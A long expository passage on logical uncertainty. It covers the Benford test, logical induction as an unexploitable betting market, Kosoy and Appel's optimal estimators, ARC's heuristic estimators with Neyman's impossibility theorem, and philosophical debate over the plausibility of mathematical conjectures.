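*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a minimum standard for such early prices. The standard uses a sequence of numbers written 3↑ⁿ3, each built by repeating the operation that produced the one before. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Probably nobody will ever know the third number's first digit.

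Every number of the form 3↑ⁿ3 is a power of 3. Mathematicians have proved that powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so about 30.1 per cent of them (log₁₀ 2) begin with 1. A sensible price for "3↑ⁿ3 begins with 1" is therefore about 0.301 when n is above 2. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it runs within a set time limit and its prices for these sentences approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A programmer could pass by writing 0.301 into the program, so the 2015 paper also defines a general test. It covers any easily recognised sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look to quick programs like tosses of a coin with some bias p. Suppose that a program k bits long picks out some of the sentences. The share of true ones among its first m picks must stay within

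c · k · √(log log m) / √m

of p, where c is the same for all programs. Tosses of a real coin would almost certainly satisfy this for some c. The paper's algorithm passes the general test by searching for simple patterns that include the sentence in question and checking how often earlier sentences in those patterns turned out to be true.

That algorithm's prices approach 1 for sentences that have a proof and 0 for sentences that have a refutation, but its prices for undecidable sentences might never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could pass the general test and also have prices that become coherent in the limit. Logical induction achieved a version of both the following year, without a comparable limit on running time.

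### A market that runs for ever

Logical induction starts with a *deductive process*, which outputs a finite list of theorems every day and never removes one. For example, the list on day n could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Each day, a ticket on each sentence also has a price from 0 to 1.

A trader here is a program that produces a trading strategy every day. Its running time on day n must be at most a fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that turns past and current prices into orders. It must be continuous, so a tiny change in prices changes the orders only slightly. One simple strategy is to compare the prices of A and "not not A". If A is 3 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.03 tickets on A and sells 0.03 tickets on "not not A". This requires no information about what A means.

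To define exploitation, we need to value tickets on sentences that nobody has settled. Call a way of marking every sentence true or false a *scenario* for day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published so far true. In a scenario W, the trader's net worth is

V = cash + Σ (tickets held on A) · W(A),

where W(A) is 1 if A is true in W and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all sentences. Cash is negative if the trader has spent more than it has received, and it holds a negative number of tickets if it has sold more than it bought.

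A trader *exploits* the market if V has a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all scenarios for each day. A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, a trader buys one ticket a day, and the theorem appears on day 10. The trader's lowest possible net worth is −4.50 dollars, on day 9, in the scenarios where the sentence is false. The theorem rules out those scenarios on day 10. From then on the trader's net worth rises by 50 cents a day in every remaining scenario, so the trader exploits the market. If PA couldn't settle the sentence, the same purchases would not exploit the market, because the possible loss would grow as fast as the possible gain.

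### How the algorithm sets the prices

The prices have to take account of traders' orders, but the orders depend on the prices. For example, a sentence that means "my price on day n is below 50 cents" is true and worth more than its price whenever that price is below 50 cents, but false and worthless otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would want to buy or sell at every price. If its orders must instead change continuously with the price, a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one will neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

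For many sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues adjust prices with a rule that adds the size of the trader's order for each sentence to its price, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Brouwer's fixed point theorem says that a continuous map from a cube of any dimension to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only tickets that cost a dollar and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any scenario. For example, if a trader orders 0.6 − p tickets at price p, the rule leaves a price of 0.6 unchanged because the trader orders no tickets at that price.

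The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to such a list that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain then stays below 1 dollar for ever. But there are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, so the algorithm first combines them into one large trading firm:

1. It lists all the traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that exceeds its limit places no order that day.
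2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars. If a copy's orders could cost it more than its budget in some scenario, the algorithm scales them down.
3. It adds up the orders, giving the copy of trader number k with budget b a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b). Trader k joins on day k.

The weighted budgets add up to 2 dollars, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any trader could exploit the market, one of that trader's copies would have unlimited gains. The copy's weight is fixed, so the firm's gains would be unlimited too. But the algorithm chooses prices that keep the firm's total gain below 1 dollar, so no trader can exploit the market.

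### What the prices are like

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this one condition. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would exploit the market if the property failed.

**Prices converge.** Suppose the price of the twin prime conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one ticket each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents a round without ever risking more than 40 cents, so the price of every sentence must converge.

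**The limits are coherent.** If the prices of Goldbach's conjecture and its negation settled at 0.70 and 0.20, a trader could buy both tickets every day for 90 cents. Exactly one of them pays $1 in every scenario, so the trader would gain 10 cents a day. Similar traders enforce Gaifman's other conditions. The final prices therefore come from a probability distribution over complete theories, and the earlier proof shows that no algorithm can compute them all.

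Prices can reflect patterns before the proofs appear. Imagine a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA has no general proof of this. The sentence "on input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for any n, and running the program would prove it, but that might take far more than n days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy tickets for less than 95 cents, wait for the proofs, and make more than 5 cents on each. The theorem applies to any list of provable sentences that an efficient program can write out, however long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

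The prices also reflect relations between unsettled sentences. In the same example, the prices on day n of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" for input n add up to nearly 1 when n is large, even if nobody can tell which is true. In the discussion below Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, extends this to analogies. If two lists contain sentences that are hard to settle, but matching sentences usually agree, the prices of each pair will move close together unless a trader can tell where the lists differ. The mathematician Mike Shulman replied that few real analogies come as two matching lists. For instance, the analogy between Thurston's conjecture and Poincaré's links only two statements, so the theorems imply little about it.

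**The price of a random-looking digit approaches its frequency.** Let the nth sentence be "the digit of π in place Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values soon become impossible to write out. Suppose no trader can compute a weighting from the prices that picks out sentences where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.10. If it were often 0.07, a trader could buy at that price and gain about 3 cents per ticket on average. The result depends on the unproved assumption that these digits look random.

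Even when each price is right, the share of sentences that turn out true may not match the prices. Suppose the first sentence depends on whether one remote digit is even, the next ten all depend on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. If the digits are unpredictable, 0.5 is the right price for every sentence. But if the 1,000 sentences in the fourth group are true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences up to that point are true. If the next 10,000 are false, the share drops to 10 per cent or less. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantee that about 80 per cent of the sentences priced near 0.80 are true applies only when that share approaches a limit.

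### Sentences that no proof will settle

The price of a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute always settles strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell to 0, a trader could buy one ticket below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in all. The trader would accumulate an unlimited number of tickets, and the sentence would always be true in some scenario. Even though the tickets would never pay out, this trader exploits the market under the definition.

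A bet on such a sentence is therefore a bet on how the open questions might be answered, and its gains are never paid out. A combination of these bets can still have a guaranteed minimum value. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't settle A or B alone. A trader buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars. Once the proof of "A or B" is found, the tickets are worth at least 10 dollars in every scenario, even though no proof in PA will ever show which ones won.

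Peano arithmetic (PA) cannot prove its own consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA" approaches 1 as n increases. But the price of "PA is consistent" stays below 1 forever, because some complete theories contain the statement that PA is inconsistent, and no theorem of PA will ever exclude them. Garrabrant and colleagues don't claim that this price is even high.

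This limits what the prices can express about general conjectures. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, its price goes to 0, because a counterexample refutes it. If PA proves it, its price goes to 1. But if it is true of the ordinary whole numbers and PA can't prove it, the price settles below 1, no matter how many even numbers satisfy it. Gaifman wanted confidence in a general claim to approach certainty as one sees all its instances, but no computable procedure can meet that condition and also have coherent prices in the limit.

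### Good prices, but when?

All the theorems are about what happens eventually, so they can't be used to predict tomorrow's price for a particular sentence. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if one changes every price on day 23 to 0, or replaces all the prices for the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that on day 17 a logical inductor might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B alone at 0.01.

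It also doesn't specify how long one has to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the bounds on convergence as uncomputable. The requirement is lenient at first, as the construction shows. Since the firm's other traders can lose at most 2 dollars in total and the firm's total gain is below 1 dollar, one copy's weighted gain must be below 3 dollars. For the copy of trader number 30 with a budget of 1 dollar, this allows an unweighted gain of up to about 6.4 billion dollars. If it gained 5 cents on each ticket, it could profit from the same mistake more than 100 billion times before the argument required the prices to improve.

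The algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries one list of prices after another and checks the firm's possible gain under every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the orders. Just 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm isn't meant for practical use, and compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which has influenced practical methods. Unlike that theory, logical induction is computable, but it doesn't meet MacFie's demand for efficiency.

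The algorithm doesn't choose which sentences deserve more thought either, so it doesn't answer Savage's question about the effort of thinking. This disappointed Corfield, who considers the reasons behind a mathematician's belief in a conjecture one of the most interesting parts of the subject. Yuan replied that how people actually use analogy is probably a question for cognitive science, whereas logical induction concerns how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

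### Why not stay with decidable questions?

MacFie avoided undecidable sentences partly because bets on them may never pay. Logical induction avoids this problem by valuing tickets in scenarios. Unlike Kosoy and Appel's scores, these values don't require sentences such as the continuum hypothesis to be really true or false.

MacFie's worry that the axioms might be contradictory is harder to dismiss. If the deductive process ever produced contradictory theorems, no scenario would be consistent with them all. No trader's net worth could then grow further, so any prices would meet the definition of a logical inductor. The theorems about good prices therefore assume that the axioms are consistent. Most mathematicians are happy to assume this of PA, but they have to do so independently of the market.

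In return, logical induction can handle a class of questions that optimal estimators could not, namely whether the digits of π in places 10ᵏ are odd. The definition of optimality didn't count the errors of a program that always answered "odd", but a trader that buys "odd" at 50 cents every day loses money whenever the digit is even. If the digits look random to efficient traders, this trader can't exploit the market, and the price approaches 50 cents.

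If an efficient program can write out a list of provable sentences, logical induction also gives *every* sentence far enough along the list a price close to 1 on its day, whereas an optimal estimator can be completely wrong about questions that seldom come up. But Kosoy and Appel's estimator for problems with solved examples runs in polynomial time, and the algorithm for logical induction doesn't. MacFie also wanted to rank rules by quality, which the logical induction criterion doesn't do. It only separates price sequences that some trader can exploit from those that none can, so it gives no reason to prefer one logical inductor to another.

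### Predicting another program

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that logical inductors could replace the perfect reasoners of game theory and economics. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes such a use in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players here are programs that can read each other's code.

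A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by a theorem of logic related to Gödel's. A practical version can only search proofs up to a certain length. If it finds none, it treats an opponent that would almost certainly cooperate the same as one that never would. Levine suggests that a program could instead use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

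This would give the program a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. But two programs that interact only once need a good price for one sentence on a particular day, and the theorems guarantee good prices only far along a sequence of similar sentences.

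## Whether plausibilities must obey the laws of probability

MacFie's definition allows an agent to price "1000003 is prime" at 0.27 and "1000003 is composite" at 0.90. But anyone could sell her both tickets for $1.17, pay out $1 whichever statement is true, and keep 17 cents without knowing anything about the number.

Suppose she also prices "1591 has a prime factor that ends in 7" at 0.50 and "37 or 43 ends in 7" at 1. Since 1591 = 37 × 43, the two statements are equivalent. An opponent could therefore buy the first ticket from her and sell her the second for a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. But the opponent has to know the factors to see this opportunity, and nobody can find them in practice if the primes are large enough.

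Both pairs of prices are incoherent by de Finetti's standard. MacFie doesn't assume the laws of probability, so we still have to work out which of them good plausibility functions obey. Kosoy and Appel have done much of this for optimal estimators.

### Laws that follow from good scores

Kosoy and Appel derive each law from the quality of the estimator. If a law failed by more than a small amount, an efficient rival could score better or an efficient trader could profit. The laws therefore hold on average over the questions that come up, but the prices for a particular question may still break them.

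The simplest law is calibration, which requires that about 30 per cent of the statements priced near 0.30 are true. Let α be the share of questions that an optimal estimator prices between a and b. The share of true statements among them then lies between

a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α),

where ε is an error of the permitted kind, such as a negligible function. If ε is 0.0001 and a quarter of all questions fall in the band, the margin is 0.02. If only one question in a hundred does, it is 0.1.

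The seller who corrected her prices for seven-digit numbers shows why this holds. She stopped at a price of 0.183 for numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, although 24.4 per cent of them are prime. Raising that price to 0.244 would improve her average Brier score by the share of such numbers times the square of the error, or about 0.001. An optimal estimator can't be noticeably improved in this way. The theorem assumes that the rival can use enough advice to record the size of the correction. Someone who prices every seven-digit number at 0.065 is also well calibrated, so calibration alone doesn't make a rule good.

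Additivity concerns two classes A and B that have no member in common. If P_A and P_B are inexploitable estimators for them, then

P_A + P_B

is an inexploitable estimator for "x is in A or B". The proof takes one line, because a trader's gain against the sum is its gain against P_A plus its gain against P_B, and both are negligible on average. For example, take products of two large primes that end in 1. Only one of the factors can end in 7, since 7 × 7 = 49. The prices of "the smaller factor ends in 7" and "the larger factor ends in 7" are each about 0.25, which gives the price of 0.5 found earlier for "either factor ends in 7".

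If B consists of everything outside A, the two prices must add up to nearly 1. Let s be the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. A trader can sell s tickets on each statement and gain s² for certain, which is about 3 cents at prices of 0.27 and 0.90. If s is negative, the trader buys instead. The average of s² must therefore be negligible. For estimators that are merely optimal, the argument needs a little advice and allows a larger error, as before.

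### Conditional prices and independence

There are two natural ways to price "x is in A" on the condition that x is in M. One is to use the formula from probability theory,

P(A | M) = P(A and M) / P(M),

with an inexploitable estimator for each part. The other is to draw questions only from M and look for an inexploitable estimator there. Kosoy and Appel prove that the first method gives a valid answer to the second problem.

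For example, suppose the bettor whose friend secretly left out multiples of 7 has time only to divide by 2, 3 and 5. If none of them divides the number, her price for "prime and not a multiple of 7" is 0.244, the same as for "prime", because no seven-digit prime is a multiple of 7. Her price for "not a multiple of 7" is 6/7. Dividing the first price by the second gives about 0.285, the share of primes among the numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 that her friend would show her.

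As with reweighted questions, the permitted error grows as the condition becomes rarer. The two estimates have separate errors, so their ratio may exceed 1 for some questions, and Kosoy and Appel cap it. The cap rarely makes much difference. Whenever "A and M" costs more than M, a trader can sell the first ticket and buy the second without risk, so the average excess must be negligible. Conversely, multiplying the price of M by the conditional price gives an inexploitable price for "A and M". The conditional price can be less accurate here, since its errors matter only when M holds.

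For independent events, probability theory allows us to multiply. Kosoy and Appel regard their version of this rule as one of their central results. Suppose that two questions come from separate random draws, with prices P₁ and P₂ and truth values T₁ and T₂. We want to know whether P₁P₂ is an inexploitable price for "both answers are yes". Its error is

P₁P₂ − T₁T₂ = P₁(P₂ − T₂) + (P₁ − T₁)T₂.

To profit from the first part, a trader would have to beat P₂ with stakes scaled by P₁. An efficient trader can calculate those stakes, so its average gain is negligible. The second part is harder because the stakes against P₁ depend on T₂, the answer to the second question, which the trader may be unable to work out. Kosoy and Appel therefore assume that an efficient algorithm can generate the second question together with its answer. A trader betting on the first question could then generate its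 own second question along with T₂, so its gain from this part is negligible too. They also need a way to generate the first question, but not its answer.

Products of large primes meet both conditions, since anyone can choose primes and multiply them. If two such products both end in 1, the price of "each has a factor that ends in 7" is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The questions may also share material, provided the first answer depends on only part of it and an efficient algorithm can generate solved examples of the second question containing that part. An efficient bettor then learns nothing useful about the first answer from the second. Kosoy and Appel don't try to define independence for all cases.

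### Equivalent statements

No such result requires the two prices for 1591 to agree, and Kosoy and Appel give an example in which similar prices should differ. It uses the one-way function f and the random strings x and y from their earlier example, where the best price is 1/2. An agent who sees both strings can count the places where both have a 1, check whether the total is odd, and price the answer at 0 or 1. If she sees only f(x) and y, the best price is 1/2. The answer is the same in both cases, and applying f to x turns the first version of the question into the second. An agent could give both versions the same price only by ignoring the answer she can easily calculate in the first, or by knowing it in the second, where she can't calculate it.

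Prices carry over between equivalent questions when the agent can move between the two forms in both directions. An efficient algorithm must be able to translate the first question into the second, and also to take the translated question and generate typical originals that lead to it. Rewriting a number from decimal into binary meets this requirement, but multiplying two primes presumably doesn't, because going back would mean factoring the product.

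### Prices conditional on a falsehood

In classical logic a false statement implies everything, which is why the bettor on a digit of π valued a bet at 500 million dollars. A conditional price avoids this absurdity because it depends on what is usually true when the condition holds, across a class of questions.

If a product of two large primes ends in 1 and its smaller factor ends in 9, we can still ask what the larger factor would end in if the smaller one ended in 3. The sensible answer is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Among products that do satisfy the condition, "the larger factor ends in 7" is always true, so an efficient estimator for those products can give it a price of 1. But this product isn't one of them, so two estimators could agree on every product that satisfies the condition and still give this one completely different prices.

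Kosoy and Appel show that this can't happen often if the condition is hard to refute. Let m be the share of questions that satisfy the condition M, and let R be an inexploitable estimator for M. Suppose that for some positive c,

R(x) ≥ c · m for every question x.

Then no question looks much less likely than average to satisfy M, so any two inexploitable estimators for prices conditional on M must be close on average over *all* questions, including those where M is false. The permitted error grows by a factor of 1/(c · m). In the example, about a quarter of the products satisfy the condition, and R is about 0.25 for every product, assuming that no efficient method does better, so the factor is 4.

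The proof uses a trader who bets on M and stakes more where the two estimators differ more. This trader can't gain noticeably, so the squared differences have nearly the same average whether we weight them by R or by the truth of M. Weighting by the truth of M leaves only questions that satisfy the condition, where the estimators nearly agree, so both averages are small. Since R is never close to 0, the estimators can't differ much on the other questions either.

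Kosoy and Appel mention a suggestion that such values could help with paradoxes in decision theory. But these values depend on the agent's ignorance. An agent who could factor the product would price the condition at 0, and the theorem would no longer give her a definite answer.

### Three requirements that conflict

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, start with laws that estimates should obey and look for an efficient algorithm that obeys them. A *heuristic estimator* G takes a mathematical expression Y and a list of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π) that takes those arguments into account. It doesn't look for arguments of its own, just as a proof checker doesn't look for proofs.

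*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimals of √101 through √120. Before any calculations, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum. The set of arguments Π plays much the same role as the resources S in MacFie's p(x|S). An earlier ARC paper (2022) also proposed that an estimator should treat the parts of an expression as independent until an argument shows a connection. Kosoy and Appel allow multiplication only where they can prove that it is safe.

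Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers three requirements:

- *Linearity:* G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for any numbers a and b.
- *Respect for proofs:* one can turn a proof that Y ≥ 0 into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above whenever it is on the list.
- *0–1 boundedness:* the estimate of a probability, or of any other share of cases, lies between 0 and 1.

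Neyman proves that no polynomial-time estimator can satisfy all three unless P = PP, even though they look harmless. The class PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of the possible assignments make a formula true. It also contains every NP problem, so if P ≠ NP, then P ≠ PP.

We can see the conflict in formulas such as

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z),

where each clause has three items joined by "or". The quantity to estimate is the share of assignments that make the formula true, which is 6/8 here. By linearity, a formula's estimate is the average of the estimates for the two formulas we get by setting one letter to true and to false. If we continue until no letters are left, we reach strings of truth values such as "(true or false or true) and (false or false or false)".

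A formula with two clauses of three letters each, all six different and none negated, has 64 possible strings of truth values. Of these, 49 have at least one "true" in each clause. The estimator receives three short proofs. The first shows that the share of strings satisfying the whole formula is 49/64. The second shows that the share is 0 if all three letters of the first clause are false, and the third shows the same for the second clause. The estimates must match these values.

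No estimate can be negative, so an average of 0 means that every estimate in it is 0. The 15 strings with an all-false clause therefore have estimates of 0. The other 49 estimates must add up to 49, and none can exceed 1, so each is exactly 1. The three proofs thus force the estimator to be right about all 64 strings. For m clauses, m + 1 short proofs do the same for 8ᵐ strings.

Any other formula with m clauses leads to strings from the same collection. By linearity, the formula's estimate is the average of the strings' estimates, which is exactly the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. An efficient estimator of this kind could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any such formula, which would imply P = PP.

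Neyman gives up 0–1 boundedness, which he considers the least important of the three properties. Without it, an estimate of 1.4 for one string could cancel an estimate of 0.6 for another, and the argument fails. Losing this property matters less than it might seem, because there is always a short proof that a share of cases lies between 0 and 1, and adding that proof to the list repairs the estimate for any one formula. But an efficient estimator can't do this for every formula at once while keeping the other two properties.

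The theorem doesn't contradict Kosoy and Appel's results, because it requires the laws to hold exactly for every formula. For a formula with 100 clauses and 300 different letters, the share is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. An estimator allowed an error of one in 100,000 could report 0 instead, and the proofs would no longer determine the estimates for the strings.

### Errors that an estimator can predict

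Christiano and colleagues add a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A Bayesian who expects to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today. They express this as *iterated estimation*:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), whenever Π includes all of Π′.

After seeing only the first digit in the square-root example, the estimator should expect its estimate after the second digit to be 90.5, its current value. A second property, *error orthogonality*, covers errors that other estimates would reveal:

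G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, whenever Π includes all of Π₁ and Π₂.

If this failed, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. In betting terms, a trader who used the estimate of X as the stake could expect to profit, at least by the estimator's own calculations.

An estimator could satisfy the first property trivially by treating expressions that contain its own output as a special case. The properties are also hard to check because they require the estimator to reason about itself, a complicated algorithm. Christiano and colleagues therefore try an objective version called *accuracy*. For a given distribution of expressions Y and a given predictor X, the average of (Y − f(Y)) · X must be zero, where f(Y) is the estimate. This means that a trader with stake X gains nothing on average.

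They test it on two problems. The first is to estimate the expected product of several normally distributed quantities that may be correlated. Computing an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard even for a small and simple set of predictors, which means it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. They conjecture that every accurate estimator is intractable. They can achieve approximate accuracy efficiently under certain assumptions about the predictors, but the general case is open. The second problem is to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. With three predictors, linear regression gives an accurate estimator. ARC reports obstacles in both problems. It has rejected accuracy as the right form of the principle and left open what should replace it.

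ARC wants such estimators mainly for neural networks because it doubts that anyone can prove precise bounds on the interesting behaviour of large networks. For example, an estimator might use an explanation of how a network works to estimate the chance of a harmful output too rare to appear in random tests.

### Who can profit from what remains

An agent who bets can't simply accept estimates outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a linear estimator gives 1.4 for a formula with x set to true and 0.4 with x set to false, and therefore their average, 0.9, for the formula itself. A ticket on each formula pays, in dollars, the fraction of assignments that satisfy it. The agent shouldn't pay $1.40 for a ticket that pays at most $1, so she lowers that price to $1. An opponent can then sell her a ticket on the whole formula for $0.90 and buy half a ticket on each of the other two from her for $0.70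 in total. The payouts cancel, and the opponent keeps $0.20.

By Neyman's theorem, every efficient rule that respects proofs and stays between 0 and 1 has such a gap somewhere, unless P = PP. But the gap may be tiny, and the theorem provides no efficient way to find it. Each letter in a formula can be true, false or still open, so a formula with 100 letters has 3¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If only one version has a gap, an opponent who is no better at calculating than the agent may never find it.

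This suggests testing any remaining incoherence by checking whether an opponent no stronger than the agent can turn it into a loss for the agent. The prices of 0.27 and 0.90 fail, because the opponent only has to add them. Different prices for a product of two large primes and for the primes themselves pass if factoring is as hard as people believe. An inexploitable estimator passes by definition when questions come from a fixed distribution.

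The test is harder to apply when the opponent chooses the questions, because one gap at each length may then give the opponent a steady profit. It also depends on what "no stronger" means. If the agent takes n² steps and the opponent n³, both run in polynomial time, but the opponent can run the agent's whole pricing rule many times in search of a gap. Logical inductors withstand every polynomial-time trader, but the algorithm that sets their prices is far slower than any of them. For satisfiable formulas, the test becomes MacFie's open question of whether a polynomial-time seller can avoid arbitrage by polynomial-time traders.

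## Whether a single conjecture has a correct plausibility

Pricing Goldbach's conjecture at 0.9 and its negation at 0.1 obeys the laws of probability, but so does pricing them at 0.2 and 0.8. Nobody knows how to settle the conjecture, so no opponent can count on a profit from betting against either set of prices. The guarantees about optimal estimators don't determine which prices are correct, because they only concern averages over many questions. Sceptics conclude that a number such as 0.9 adds nothing to saying that one is fairly confident.

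### How much checked cases are worth

Gottlob Frege wrote in 1884 that numbers are unfavourable ground for induction, because they lack the uniformity that makes induction reliable in other fields. One sample of pure copper melts at the same temperature as the next, but 6 and 7 have little in common apart from being consecutive. MacFie reads this as a statistical point that we can't treat the truth values of "6 has the property" and "7 has the property" as random draws from one population, because they are different statements and we can tell them apart.

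Corfield gives two examples of patterns that hold for a while and then fail. Fermat conjectured that 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is always prime. This is true for n = 0 to 4, which give 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65537, but n = 5 gives 4294967297 = 641 × 6700417. The other example concerns li(x), which estimates the number of primes below x. When Corfield wrote in 2001, mathematicians knew that the estimate was too high for x up to 10¹² and had good evidence that it was too high up to 10³⁰. But they had also proved that it becomes too low somewhere before 10⁴⁰⁰, apparently near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is too far to reach by checking one number after another.

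Gödel nevertheless thought that checking cases makes some general statements more probable. His example was the statement that the decimals of π from the nth to the n²-th are never all 0. Boolos asked when the probability of this statement would pass 0.999.

If we treat the decimals of π as independent random digits, the chance that all n² − n + 1 digits in the stretch for n are 0 is 1 in 1,000 for n = 2 and 1 in 10 million for n = 3. The chances for larger n are too small to matter. The price is therefore just under 0.999 after we check n = 1 and about 0.9999999 after n = 2. Boolos's threshold falls at n = 2, and we need only the decimals 1415 to reach it.

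But the digits of π aren't random, and the serious doubt is whether they follow a pattern nobody has noticed. Suppose two people each give a probability of 0.005 to a hidden pattern that eventually produces a long enough run of zeros. One puts the chance that the first failure comes after n at 0.005/(n + 1). The other expects failures to come later and puts it at 0.005/(1 + log₁₀ n). If no failure turns up, the first person's price passes 0.999 at n = 5, but the second person's doesn't until about n = 10,500, which requires checking 110 million decimals. For someone who suspects that any failure lies beyond the reach of every computer, the price will never pass 0.999. Boolos's question has an answer only after we choose one of these assumptions, and we can't make that choice from the checked digits.

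A much older model leads to the opposite of Gödel's claim. Laplace imagined drawing balls from a bag of black and white balls in unknown proportion, putting each one back. If all m balls so far have been white, his rule gives a probability of

(m + 1)/(m + n + 1)

that the next n will be white too. After a million white balls, this is about one half for the next million and about 1 in 1,000 for the next billion. For all future draws together it is 0. As Corfield points out, a conjecture about infinitely many numbers would then stay at 0 however many cases we checked. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz accepted this conclusion for instances alone, but he thought that other kinds of evidence could give a conjecture a positive probability.

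For some statements, though, instances are strong evidence. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. MacFie cites a result about statements of this kind: if any counterexample exists, a large map drawn at random is almost certain to be one. This is because nearly every large map contains any given small map, and a map can't be colourable if part of it isn't. Suppose that, if the theorem were false, 99 per cent of maps of some size would be counterexamples. Colouring one random map of that size with four colours would then raise the theorem's price from 0.5 to 0.99. Goldbach's conjecture has no such structure, because one even number that isn't a sum of two primes wouldn't make other even numbers fail. Frege's complaint is therefore fair for many conjectures about numbers, but not for every general statement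 in mathematics.

### One number in two classes

MacFie asks whether people should be expected to agree on plausibilities and lists several reasons why they may not. They have to decide which class of questions a conjecture belongs to and how often each question in the class comes up. The conjecture may have neither a proof nor a refutation, which leaves the bet undefined. Several functions may also be equally good for the class but assign different plausibilities to the conjecture.

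Fermat's conjecture shows how much a price depends on the class. Suppose someone in Fermat's day has to price "4294967297 is prime", the first case he had not confirmed. If she thinks of it as the next number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1, she has seen five successes in five cases, and Laplace's rule gives 6/7, or about 0.86. If she thinks of it as a number of about that size, the prime number theorem gives 1/22.2, or about 0.045. If she then checks that none of the 25 primes below 100 divides it, the second price rises to about 0.37, still less than half the first.

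MacFie's theory doesn't determine which of these prices is correct. If the class contains all whole numbers, the person setting prices could compute whether a number has Fermat's form and give such numbers a special price. But there is at most one of them for each length, so no price she gives them noticeably affects her average score. If the class contains only Fermat's numbers, there is only one question of each size, and a program can store the answers.

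The input distribution leaves similar freedom. One could pick a conjecture at random from all those in recent papers, or pick a paper first and then one conjecture from it. Under the first scheme, a paper with ten conjectures counts ten times as much as a paper with one. If authors who make many conjectures at once are less careful about each, the first scheme gives a lower price for "this conjecture is true". Neither scheme is obviously the correct one.

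This kind of arbitrariness also arises outside mathematics. MacFie compares it with Solomonoff's theory, in which the weight of a string depends on the programming language used to describe it, so a suitable language can give any single string almost any probability. But some prices hardly depend on such choices. Corfield thinks that most mathematicians would stay at 1/10 for a particular value of an uncomputed digit of π until a computer reached it, even if a cluster of 9s turned up shortly before. They would do so because they, like everyone who knows about decimals, have no reason to favour any digit. Neither coherence nor the rule to maximise expected utility requires 1/10.

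### Pólya's patterns

George Pólya, who drew on his own research for examples, believed that mathematicians' guesses follow definite patterns. If A implies B and we find that B is true, A becomes more credible. If A is analogous to B and B becomes more credible, so does A. Corfield gives these patterns a Bayesian reading. When A implies B, Bayes's rule reduces to

P(A | B) = P(A)/P(B),

so a conjecture with a price of 0.3 rises to 0.6 if we confirm a consequence that we had priced at 0.5. It rises only to 0.33 if we had priced the consequence at 0.9. Surprising consequences are better evidence, as mathematicians would expect.

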